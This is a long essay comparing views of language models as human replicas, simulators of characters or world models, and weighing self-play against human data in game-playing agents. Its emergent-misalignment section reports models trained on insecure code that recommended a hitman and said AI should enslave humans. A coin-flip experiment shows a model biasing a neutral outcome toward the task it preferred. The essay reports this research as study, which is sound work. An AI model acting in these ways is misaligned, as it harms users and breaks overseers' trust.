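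What a child sees can help with learning the meanings of words. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn on his head from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. The network learned to match what people said with what the camera showed at the time. The researchers then gave it a word, such as "ball", and four pictures. It chose the correct picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

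The experiment shows that a general learning method can connect some words to objects from a small part of one child's experience. But it tested only 22 categories, and the network received typed transcripts, so it did not have to separate words from a stream of sound. The network also could not point at things, ask for them or see how a mother reacted. The child did all of these, so the recordings used to train the network included the results of his actions.

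Karpathy suggests another reason why people need fewer words. A language model trains on a book by predicting each token, but Karpathy told Patel that he uses the text more as a set of prompts for his own thinking and for conversations with friends, and learns by working with the information. He said developers can't simply have a model write such reflections and train on them, because the reflections are much less varied than they look. A model asked ten times about the same chapter gives much the same answer each time, and too much training on such text makes the model worse.

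### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

People might learn more from each word than models do because of what evolution has built into them, or because they have a better way of learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued for the second explanation in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He observed that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

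Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain how quickly people learn some skills. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but our ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. He recalled that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time in his parents' house. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone specifically for mathematics or programming. If people learn these quickly and reliably too, he argued, they probably have a better general method of learning than models do. Patel noted that models already outperform the average person in both fields, but Sutskever's argument is about how much practice a learner needs, not how well it eventually performs.

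The argument is good but doesn't rule out other explanations. A student who starts programming at 15 already has years of practice with language, planning and following instructions, which all draw on older abilities. People also invented programming languages and mathematical notation for other people to use, and they tend to abandon the ones that nobody can learn. New skills may therefore suit the human mind partly because culture has adapted them to it.

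Even if Sutskever is right, evolution would have produced the better learning method. His argument supports Patel's view that evolution passes on a way of learning, and it counts against treating pretraining as a full replacement for evolution. It also gives Sutton some support, because Sutskever thinks a learner driver improves without a teacher by using a value function that works from the first minutes.

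Sutskever said he had ideas about what the missing method might be but could not discuss them publicly, so nobody outside his company can judge them. He also said that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could be an obstacle. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that he expects present methods to keep improving but that "something important" will still be missing.

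## Do language models copy people, or do they model the world?

If pretraining produces a replica of people, researchers should be able to test how closely it resembles them. The replica should take on human characters, including unpleasant ones. It should make more mistakes on material that people rarely write, and it should choose as people do in psychology experiments. None of these results would contradict Sutton's objection that such a replica cannot predict what will happen.

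### A simulator of characters

To continue a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum, a base model has to keep track of what the speaker believes and wants. This is the basis of the idea that a language model is a simulator. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) traces the idea to the pseudonymous writer janus, who set it out in 2022, and to Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who developed it the following year. Supporters compare the network to the laws of physics and its characters to objects that obey those laws. The same network can write both a detective and a murderer without wanting either to succeed.

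Shanahan's group gave the example of a chatbot answering questions in a game of twenty questions. A person would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot may not have chosen one. If the user gives up, asks for the answer, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. "Ghost" suggests one spirit with one identity, so it describes this behaviour less well than "shape shifter", a phrase Karpathy used in *The space of minds*.

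The assistants people use seem to have a steadier character than that. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Training on a particular answer then makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it.

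A strict version of this idea treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the network starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to leave an unmentioned security hole, then each insecure program in the training data multiplies the odds of malice by ten. Two such programs bring the odds to about even (1/99 × 10 × 10 ≈ 1). Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong, but their account does predict the direction of the effect.

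Some of their evidence comes from odd things assistants write. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A developer seems to have little reason to train a model to say this, but a person in that job might write it.

Other evidence comes from inside the networks, where researchers can often find a direction of activity that corresponds to a trait and strengthen or weaken it to see what changes. Marks and colleagues describe work that found such a direction for being an assistant. It was already present at the end of pretraining, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional human characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that base models encode emotion as clearly as models trained to follow instructions.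 Marks and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this kind of evidence, since the patterns researchers can interpret may be disproportionately the ones left over from pretraining.

### How a narrow task can change a character

Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas, is the most striking evidence for the persona account. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, whereas the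 original model gave none. For example, it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and it declared that AI should enslave humans. The newer GPT-4.1, trained the same way, gave harmful answers about 50 per cent of the time.

The control experiments show why this looks like a change of character. Training on secure code did not make the model broadly misaligned, and neither did training on the same insecure code when users in the data explicitly asked for it, say for teaching. A person who supplies flawed code on request is being helpful, unlike one who slips it in unasked.

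Researchers have since found something like this character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that pushes the original model towards misalignment when strengthened. The pretraining passages that activated this pattern most were quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern produced harmful answers up to 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful training. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated these patterns and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

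However, training on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, whereas training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The persona account can explain this difference, because a model can learn how the Assistant behaves from answers in the Assistant's own voice but not from a villain's speech in a novel. But Vetter and colleagues point out that the style of machine-written text could also be responsible, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations. They also had to use a public collection of web pages in place of the models' actual training data, which the developers have not disclosed.

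"Character" may also suggest more consistency than the models have. The result resembles a mixture of characters more than a single harmful one. Four out of five of GPT-4o's answers in the main experiment were not harmful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. It also reports that a model's internal response to a question before the harmful training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

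Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, so it does not depend on a developer having first trained a well-behaved assistant. This supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining. However, the researchers had to put each question inside a programming task to get an answer at all, and it was sometimes hard to tell a harmful answer from more insecure code.

### Does the Assistant remain a character?

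If later training only selected a character, the network should go on simulating everything else as before. Marks and colleagues report an experiment that contradicts this prediction. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flipped a coin to decide which task to give it: a simple problem about dice for heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The passage ended partway through the user's turn, just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Over 50 variations, the post-trained model consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each side about even odds.

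The coin is not part of the Assistant's character, so a neutral simulator would not bias it. The base model also predicted the coin better. In this case, the later training, which was meant to make the network a more agreeable assistant, made it a worse model of the world.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found another change by measuring entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. They had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then ran each model on all the answers. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. The base version of one of these models, Llama 3.1 70B, showed no such difference. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and grew with model size.

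Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that a trained assistant, unlike a base model, has largely settled on the topic of its reply to an open question before it writes the first word. The example of a chatbot playing twenty questions without an object in mind may therefore describe a base model better than a current assistant. They interpret their results as a shift from simulating a character to "enaction", in which the network treats the Assistant's words as its own actions. The measurements show that a network responds differently to its own text, but not that it identifies with the Assistant in any richer sense, since repeated training on one speaker's lines might be enough to make it confident about that speaker.

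Later training also makes models worse copies of the general population. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports that several studies have found that base models match the spread of opinions in human surveys more closely than post-trained models, which give much the same answers whichever person they are asked to imitate. A base model is close to Karpathy's statistical distillation of humanity, and developers turn it into a narrower assistant.

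### Errors that follow the statistics of text

Biologists often explain an animal's abilities by the problems its ancestors had to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends less on hidden food. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applied the same reasoning to language models. A system trained to predict internet text should do best when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

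They tested this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The same rule decodes any message, whether or not it makes sense. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97 per cent if the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent if it was not.

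GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. Shifting letters by 13 places is a popular way to hide spoilers and jokes online, and it appears over 100 times as often in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

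People also rely on likelihood, and often miss a misprint because they know what the word should be. But someone who can decode a cipher with a shift of 13 by hand can also decode one with a shift of 12, and is unlikely to write a fluent sentence about the apocalypse by mistake. GPT-4's answer reads like a guess at what somebody might have written, with little connection to the coded letters.

McCoy and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), examined OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did substantially better than its predecessors on many of the tests, but it was still more accurate on likely answers than on unlikely ones in all four tasks they compared. Pretraining still influenced its answers, though less than before. o1 is now two years old, and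 a current model can write a short program that decodes any shift cipher exactly, so the old percentages are a poor guide to how often today's assistants fail.

These errors are awkward for anyone who takes the persona account as a full description. Marks and colleagues argue that such mistakes come from the limits of the underlying network, just as a novelist who is bad at chess will write an unconvincing grandmaster. That is plausible, but it makes their account harder to test, because they can attribute human-like behaviour to the persona and strange behaviour to the network. The term "ghost" fits these errors better, because Karpathy always used it to mean an imperfect replica. He didn't predict which imperfections to expect, but McCoy and colleagues did.

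### Predicting people in experiments

A more direct test of likeness is whether a language model can predict what people do in psychology experiments. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz and colleagues described the largest such test. They collected the results of 160 experiments on memory, gambling, learning and decision-making, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and wrote each experiment out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' choices and named the new model Centaur.

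In all but one case, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than the specialised models psychologists had built for those experiments. Its average advantage was about 0.13 in log probability per choice, which means it typically gave the choice a person actually made about 14 per cent more probability than the specialised model did (e^0.13 ≈ 1.14). It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

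The comparison with Llama before this extra training is more relevant to the ghost claim. Centaur's advantage over the original Llama was about 0.14, almost the same as its advantage over the specialised models, so a network trained mainly to predict text could anticipate people's choices nearly as well as theories designed for the purpose. This is strong evidence that human text contains a good deal of information about how people choose, well beyond what they say about their choices.

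Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with an order to press one particular key. Centaur still often predicted what people had done under the original instructions, though someone who understood the new order would have expected people to press that key.

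Both results suggest that Centaur learned regularities in the recorded choices without acquiring the limits and the understanding that produced them. Its predictions can still be useful without explaining human behaviour. But matching people's choices is weak evidence that a system thinks as they do, particularly outside the tasks it was trained on.

### Can predicting text produce a model of the world?

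A world model predicts what will happen next, as the transition model in Sutton's agent does. Sutton told Patel that people have world models and that language models merely mimic people.

Predicting speech and predicting events overlap in practice, because people write down what happened. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that internet text includes news reports and the results sections of scientific papers. To predict a results section well, a network would have to anticipate the experiment's outcome, while the scientist only had to run the experiment and describe it. Predicting text can therefore be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky gave the example of a list in which each number is followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The list's writer could start from the primes, but a network reading from left to right has to factorise each number to predict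 them.

That shows what perfect prediction would require, but real networks may find shortcuts. Kenneth Li and colleagues investigated this in 2023 with the board game Othello. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in millions of games, which it received only as lists of squares such as "E3, D3, C4". They gave it no description of the board or the rules. After training, almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

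The researchers next trained a second, simple network to read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. This network identified whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate of about 2 per cent. They then changed the activity to encode a board with one disc flipped. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game, so it was evidently using the encoded board to predict moves.

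Othello is the best case for the view that imitation can produce a world model. The moves fully determine the state of the game, and millions of games cover its simple rules thoroughly. The results were more mixed in 2024, when Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Its directions were almost always valid, but the street map they implied contained roads that do not exist, some of them passing over others. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent, whereas a driver with a real map would have found a way round.

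In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula that best described the network's answers was nonsensical, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. Three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to apply the right law when given examples, though it must have appeared many times in their training data.

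The network in the orbit study had knowledge that was useful for the predictions it had practised but poor for a related question. This does not prove that such networks have no world model, as is sometimes claimed. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he certainly had a model of where Mars would be next month, but he lacked a principle that would also cover a falling apple. Vafa and colleagues found much the same limitation in Othello networks, which tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

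The dispute is therefore about how well a network's world model carries over to new questions. The Othello result contradicts Sutton's flat denial that language models model the world, but the evidence fits his emphasis on action better. Each of these networks learned from records of what others did, and the taxi network failed when it had to predict the result of an action that no driver in the data had taken.

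### What a capable agent has to know

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, whether or not anyone designed it to have one.

The proof works by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time, but we don't know that. We ask a capable agent to press the button 100 times and choose one of two goals: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 20 and "at most k" when k is 95, and it should switch at around 70. We can recover the probability from its choices alone by finding where it switches. We can recover the whole model by repeating this for every action and situation.

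The estimate gets more accurate as the goals get longer, for the same reason that 1,000 tosses reveal a biased coin more reliably than ten. The bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in a goal. The estimate is less precise for agents that fail more often. An agent that only pursues goals one step ahead doesn't need a world model, because it can act well without comparing how likely different outcomes are.

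This result is useful to both sides. It supports Sutton's view that an intelligent agent needs a transition model, by proving it for capable agents. But the theorem applies however the agent learned, so a language model that can reliably achieve long and varied goals in an environment must have a model of that environment, even if it learned from text. The theorem doesn't show that any particular language model is this capable. It also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and that the environment's rules never change, which holds for a board game but not for most offices.

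### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tournaments test whether a system can predict events by asking it questions about elections, prices or wars. Nobody knows the answers yet, so a model cannot have read them during training. Organisers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

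On ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best language model scored about 0.10 in October 2025, while a group of expert human forecasters scored about 0.08 (lower is better). In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to amateurs and experts, and in 2026 an AI won it.

This makes it hard to argue that systems built on language models can predict only what a person would say. Even if they forecast by working out what a good human forecaster would write, calling this mimicry doesn't distinguish it from knowledge when the forecasts are consistently more accurate than those of the people competing. These systems usually also search the news and combine several forecasts, so the result reflects the whole system, not the language model alone.

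Sutton's stronger objection was that a model will not be surprised when its prediction fails, and will not change. Asvin G. and Lindsey have evidence against the first claim. They found an internal signal that tracks how unlikely the latest token was under the model's earlier prediction. When they altered this signal, the model's confidence about the following tokens changed. In a limited sense, the network registers surprise and adjusts to it. But the adjustment lasts only while the text is in the model's context, so Sutton's point about lasting change still stands.

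Forecasters in a tournament also predict only events they cannot influence. An animal mostly needs to predict what its own next move will do, and skill at forecasting elections does not guarantee that ability.

### Language models as cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, argued in *Science* in March 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They think the debate about what sort of mind a language model is starts from a mistake.

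Some researchers compare a language model to a market price. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a harvest or a shortage, and a baker can act on it without meeting any of them. The price is useful even though it involves no understanding of wheat. In their view, a language model summarises a vast body of writing in a form that people can question and rearrange, but like any summary, it loses detail.

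Farrell and colleagues reject the comparison between language models and animals because a language model does not explore the world to find out what is true. In 2023 Gopnik, who studies how children learn, tested this difference with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. They asked children, adults and several language models to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is the object most closely associated with a compass, but the round bottom of a teapot can be traced. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and most of the models did worse. Those models are now old and the puzzle has been public for years, so the result is better as an illustration of Gopnik's point than as evidence of what current models can do.

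The ghost picture also fails on their account, because a ghost is a person or at least an imitation of one. A language model is more like a library, which contains the words of a million authors without being a replica of any of them, and it would be a mistake to ask what a library is like as a person. Karpathy's "first contact" with a new kind of intelligence would, on this view, be contact with a new way of organising what people already know. The practical questions would then be the ones people ask about print or markets, such as who controls the technology, who gets paid and whose knowledge it leaves out.

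This is a good description of how most people use a chatbot, and it explains how a system can hold so much knowledge about the world without having been anywhere in it. A library's atlas, for example, is an accurate model of coastlines. The description explains less well why training on a few thousand examples of insecure code should make a model recommend a hitman, since adding bad programming manuals to a library does not change the advice in its medical books. Researchers needed the idea of a character to predict that result.

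The comparison also fits less well when a model acts for hours with little supervision, because a library does not write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Farrell and colleagues could reply that bureaucracies and companies also act, and produce results that none of their members chose. But we describe companies as pursuing goals and responding to events, and we use those goals to predict their behaviour. If a language model can be a cultural technology in the way that a company is, calling it one does not rule out treating it as an agent.

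## Does an agent that starts without human data end up better?

Sutton expects that systems built on human knowledge will eventually lose to systems that learn from their own experience. Nobody can test this yet on office work or scientific research. Games come closest to a fair comparison, because for several games researchers have built both a program that started from human play and one that did not.

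### Go

AlphaGo began by imitating people. Smartmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* describes how DeepMind trained a neural network on 30 million positions from strong players' games until it could guess where a person would move. The program then played millions of games against itself, and a second network learned from those games to estimate who was winning. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

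Starting from human games did not limit AlphaGo to human moves. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recounts that almost all the commentators thought no person would have played its 37th move in the second game. DeepMind's engineers put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned which moves people usually play, but its search and self-play led it to choose a different one.

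DeepMind (2017) then left out the human games. Its new program, AlphaGo Zero, knew only the rules and began with random play. According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had needed months of training, and in three days it played 4.9 million games. A person playing one game a day would need more than 13,000 years to play that many. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero then beat the older version 100 games to none.

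AlphaGo Zero teaches itself by looking ahead. For any position, its network gives a probability to each legal move and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using more of them on moves that seem to work out well. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.4 and move B only 0.1, but the search shows that A loses a group of stones. If the program uses 320 simulations on A and 960 on B, training shifts the network's probabilities towards 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. Training also shifts the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result, and the improved network makes the next search better.

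AlphaGo Zero learns by imitating an example of a good action at every move, and its own search supplies the examples. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* explains that the program therefore doesn't have to work out which of its many moves won the game. The podcast's introduction calls the move the search suggests "strictly better", which is a little too strong because a search can be wrong. But the method shows that a learner can improve far beyond its starting point by imitation if something keeps improving the examples.

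The 100–0 score exaggerates how much AlphaGo Zero gained by avoiding human data, because its developers had also redesigned the network. They estimated that two changes to the design were worth about 600 points each on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use for ratings. A player who is d points stronger should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game on average, counting a win as 1. An advantage of 1,200 points gives 0.999, so the new design alone might explain nearly all of the result.

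AlphaGo Master is a better comparison. It used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, still beat it by 89 games to 11, though it needed 21 days of training to overtake Master. Master had beaten 60 of the world's top players online, so human data had evidently not stopped it from becoming much stronger than people.

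The developers also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict human moves, which makes it closer to what Karpathy calls a ghost. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. The copy never practised against itself after learning from people, so this result doesn't show that imitation is bad preparation for self-play.

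AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human openings and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. It took surprisingly long to learn ladders, a simple capturing sequence that human beginners learn early. In 2018 its successor, AlphaZero, used the same general method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program which at the time evaluated positions using rules people had written.

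Programs that learn this way can still have serious weaknesses. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, an open Go program that had learned mainly by playing itself. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo played at a superhuman level, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Self-play had made KataGo very good against opponents like itself, but those opponents apparently did not expose this weakness enough. The study does not show that training on human games would have prevented it.

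### StarCraft

StarCraft II is a much harder game for a program that starts by playing randomly. Two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. In 2019 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind reported that their program AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players.

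DeepMind first trained AlphaStar on 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone produced an agent better than about 84 per cent of players. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning in a "league", where the main agents played each other, earlier versions of themselves and agents trained specifically to find their weaknesses. AlphaStar needed the league because StarCraft strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that practises only against its latest copy may learn to beat it and forget how to beat an older one.

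AlphaStar performed so much worse without human data that the researchers called the data critical. It has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game can last thousands of steps, so learning from scratch is very hard. AlphaStar also kept using human data after the imitation stage. Training penalised it for straying too far from human play, and sometimes rewarded it for following the order in which a human player had constructed buildings and units. This kept it practising strategies that it might otherwise have abandoned before learning to use them well.

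OpenAI Five suggests that not every complicated video game requires human examples. It learned Dota 2, in which teams of five heroes fight each other, through ten months of self-play, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions by two games to none. But OpenAI's engineers still gave it plenty of help in finding out what was worth doing. They added rewards for intermediate achievements such as collecting gold, wrote scripts for some decisions and restricted the choice of heroes.

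### Finding diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft has no opponent, so a game doesn't end in a win or a loss. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron, make an iron pickaxe, and search deep underground. This takes a skilled person about 20 minutes.

In 2022 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI started from videos of people playing, in a project called video pretraining (VPT). The videos did not show which keys the players had pressed, which is a version of the correspondence problem. The researchers therefore paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keyboard and mouse input. They trained a network on these recordings to infer the action between one frame and the next. This network labelled 70,000 hours of online video, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play.

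This network then trained with reinforcement learning, earning rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It eventually made the pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games. An agent trained the same way from random weights earned almost no reward, so imitation got the learning started.

Three years later, Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that DreamerV3 had found diamonds without any human examples. It learned a world model from its own play, which predicted what the screen would show next and whether a reward would come. It then practised by choosing actions inside the model and learning from the imagined results. One real experience could support many imagined ones, so the agent learned more from each hour of play. It also received a reward for each of 12 steps towards the diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent in the experiment found at least one diamond.

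This result is weaker evidence against the need for imitation than it looks, because the researchers had made the task easier. DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions that included ready-made crafting commands, whereas the VPT agent had to move a mouse and drag items on the screen. The researchers also made blocks break much faster for DreamerV3, since an agent exploring at random rarely keeps hitting one block long enough to break it at normal speed.

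Later in 2025, Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap went back to human recordings for Dreamer 4. They wanted an agent that could learn without practising in the real environment, because an untrained agent's mistakes could damage a robot. Dreamer 4 learned its world model from about 2,500 hours of play by OpenAI's contractors, copied the players to get a starting policy, and then improved by trial and error inside that world model. It used a mouse and keyboard, and did better than agents that only imitated the same recordings.

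| Agent | Human play | Controls | Practice in the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 hours of video | Mouse and keyboard | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games |
| DreamerV3 | None | Short list of simplified actions | Yes | All agents found a diamond |
| Dreamer 4 | About 2,500 hours | Mouse and keyboard | No | Diamond in 0.7 per cent of hour-long games |

The percentages are not comparable because the tasks and time limits differ. Dreamer 4 is interesting mainly because it learned from the recordings what actions do, as well as what people tend to do, and could then try things the players had not. Sutton wants an agent to learn its transition model from its own actions, but Dreamer 4 learned a usable one from other people's actions, though they were playing the same game with the same controls.

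### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. Nobody can get far alone, so players support one another's armies, though they sometimes betray each other. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. Players normally negotiate, but researchers have also studied a version in which they communicate only through their moves.

In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent called DORA to play the silent version of Diplomacy using only self-play. One DORA playing against six agents that had learned from human games took about 11 per cent of the points, less than the 14 per cent that each of seven equal players would average. But one of the human-trained agents playing against six DORAs took only about 1 per cent, so neither type was simply the better player.

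DORA's copies had developed their own conventions for whom to support and when to attack, and these made little sense to players who had learned from people. Keeping left is likewise safe where everyone does it, but a driver who learned it there and kept doing it in France would be dangerous.

The same group's next agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play but stayed close to human behaviour. Its rule for choosing an action a was roughly

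π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose the action, Q(a) is its expected value to the agent, and λ determines how strongly the agent prefers human behaviour. Suppose people choose a familiar alliance 90 per cent of the time and a surprise attack 10 per cent. The alliance has an expected value of 0.2 and the attack 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses the alliance about 77 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.01, it almost always attacks. A high λ makes the agent a copy of people, and a λ close to zero makes it ignore them.

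In 2022 the researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. The two versions finished first and third among players who played at least five games, and DORA finished well behind them. Later that year the company, by then called Meta, combined a similar method with a language model to build Cicero, an agent that could negotiate. In 40 online games of the full version of Diplomacy against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once.

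### When starting from nothing wins

Go and Diplomacy gave different results partly because Go has two players and Diplomacy has seven. In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, some strategy does at least as well on average as any opponent, and self-play can approach it without human data. With seven players, no such guarantee exists. The best move depends on what the other players expect, and an agent that has only played against copies of itself may have the wrong expectations.

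A good simulator is also important. AlphaGo Zero's three days of games involved more than a trillion simulated moves, assuming about 150 moves per game. Each simulated move took little compute and was accurate because the program had the exact rules. DreamerV3 didn't have the rules, so it learned its own simulator. It still needed software that could be restarted after every mistake, and it took 100 million steps.

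AlphaGo Zero also had a clear score and an opponent that improved alongside it. A beginner who always loses to a champion learns very little from another loss. A game's result carries 1 bit of information when a win and a loss are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits on average when the chance of a win is 1 per cent. A program that plays its own latest version nearly always has an equal opponent. Minecraft has no such score or opponent, so DreamerV3 relied on people to divide the search for a diamond into 12 rewarded steps.

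Most useful work doesn't meet several of these conditions. A company cannot replay the same year thousands of times, and there may be no agreed score for how well it has done. Karpathy's comparison of Go to a harder tic-tac-toe understates the difficulty of the game, which has around 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, but the evidence supports his underlying point that Go is closed. A move that wins in AlphaGo Zero's simulation would also win on a real board because the simulation leaves out nothing that matters, whereas nobody can be sure of that with a simulated customer or hospital.

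Silver and Sutton concede that agents trained in simulation did not progress to open-ended problems. Even AlphaProof started from human proofs, although a computer can check every step of a proof. Silver and Sutton expect grounded actions and rewards to make that progress possible, but we can't learn from games whether this is true.

### A company built on starting from nothing

David Silver is now trying to make that jump. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he thinks large language models are fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. He says his company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims for an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the main model for the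 project.

The company's investors describe a stricter method than Silver's earlier paper with Sutton did. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital promise "No pre-training. No imitation." They imagine a system that learns everything from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs through its own actions. Investors have an interest in making the plan sound bold, so their description is better evidence of the company's ambition than of its engineers' daily work.

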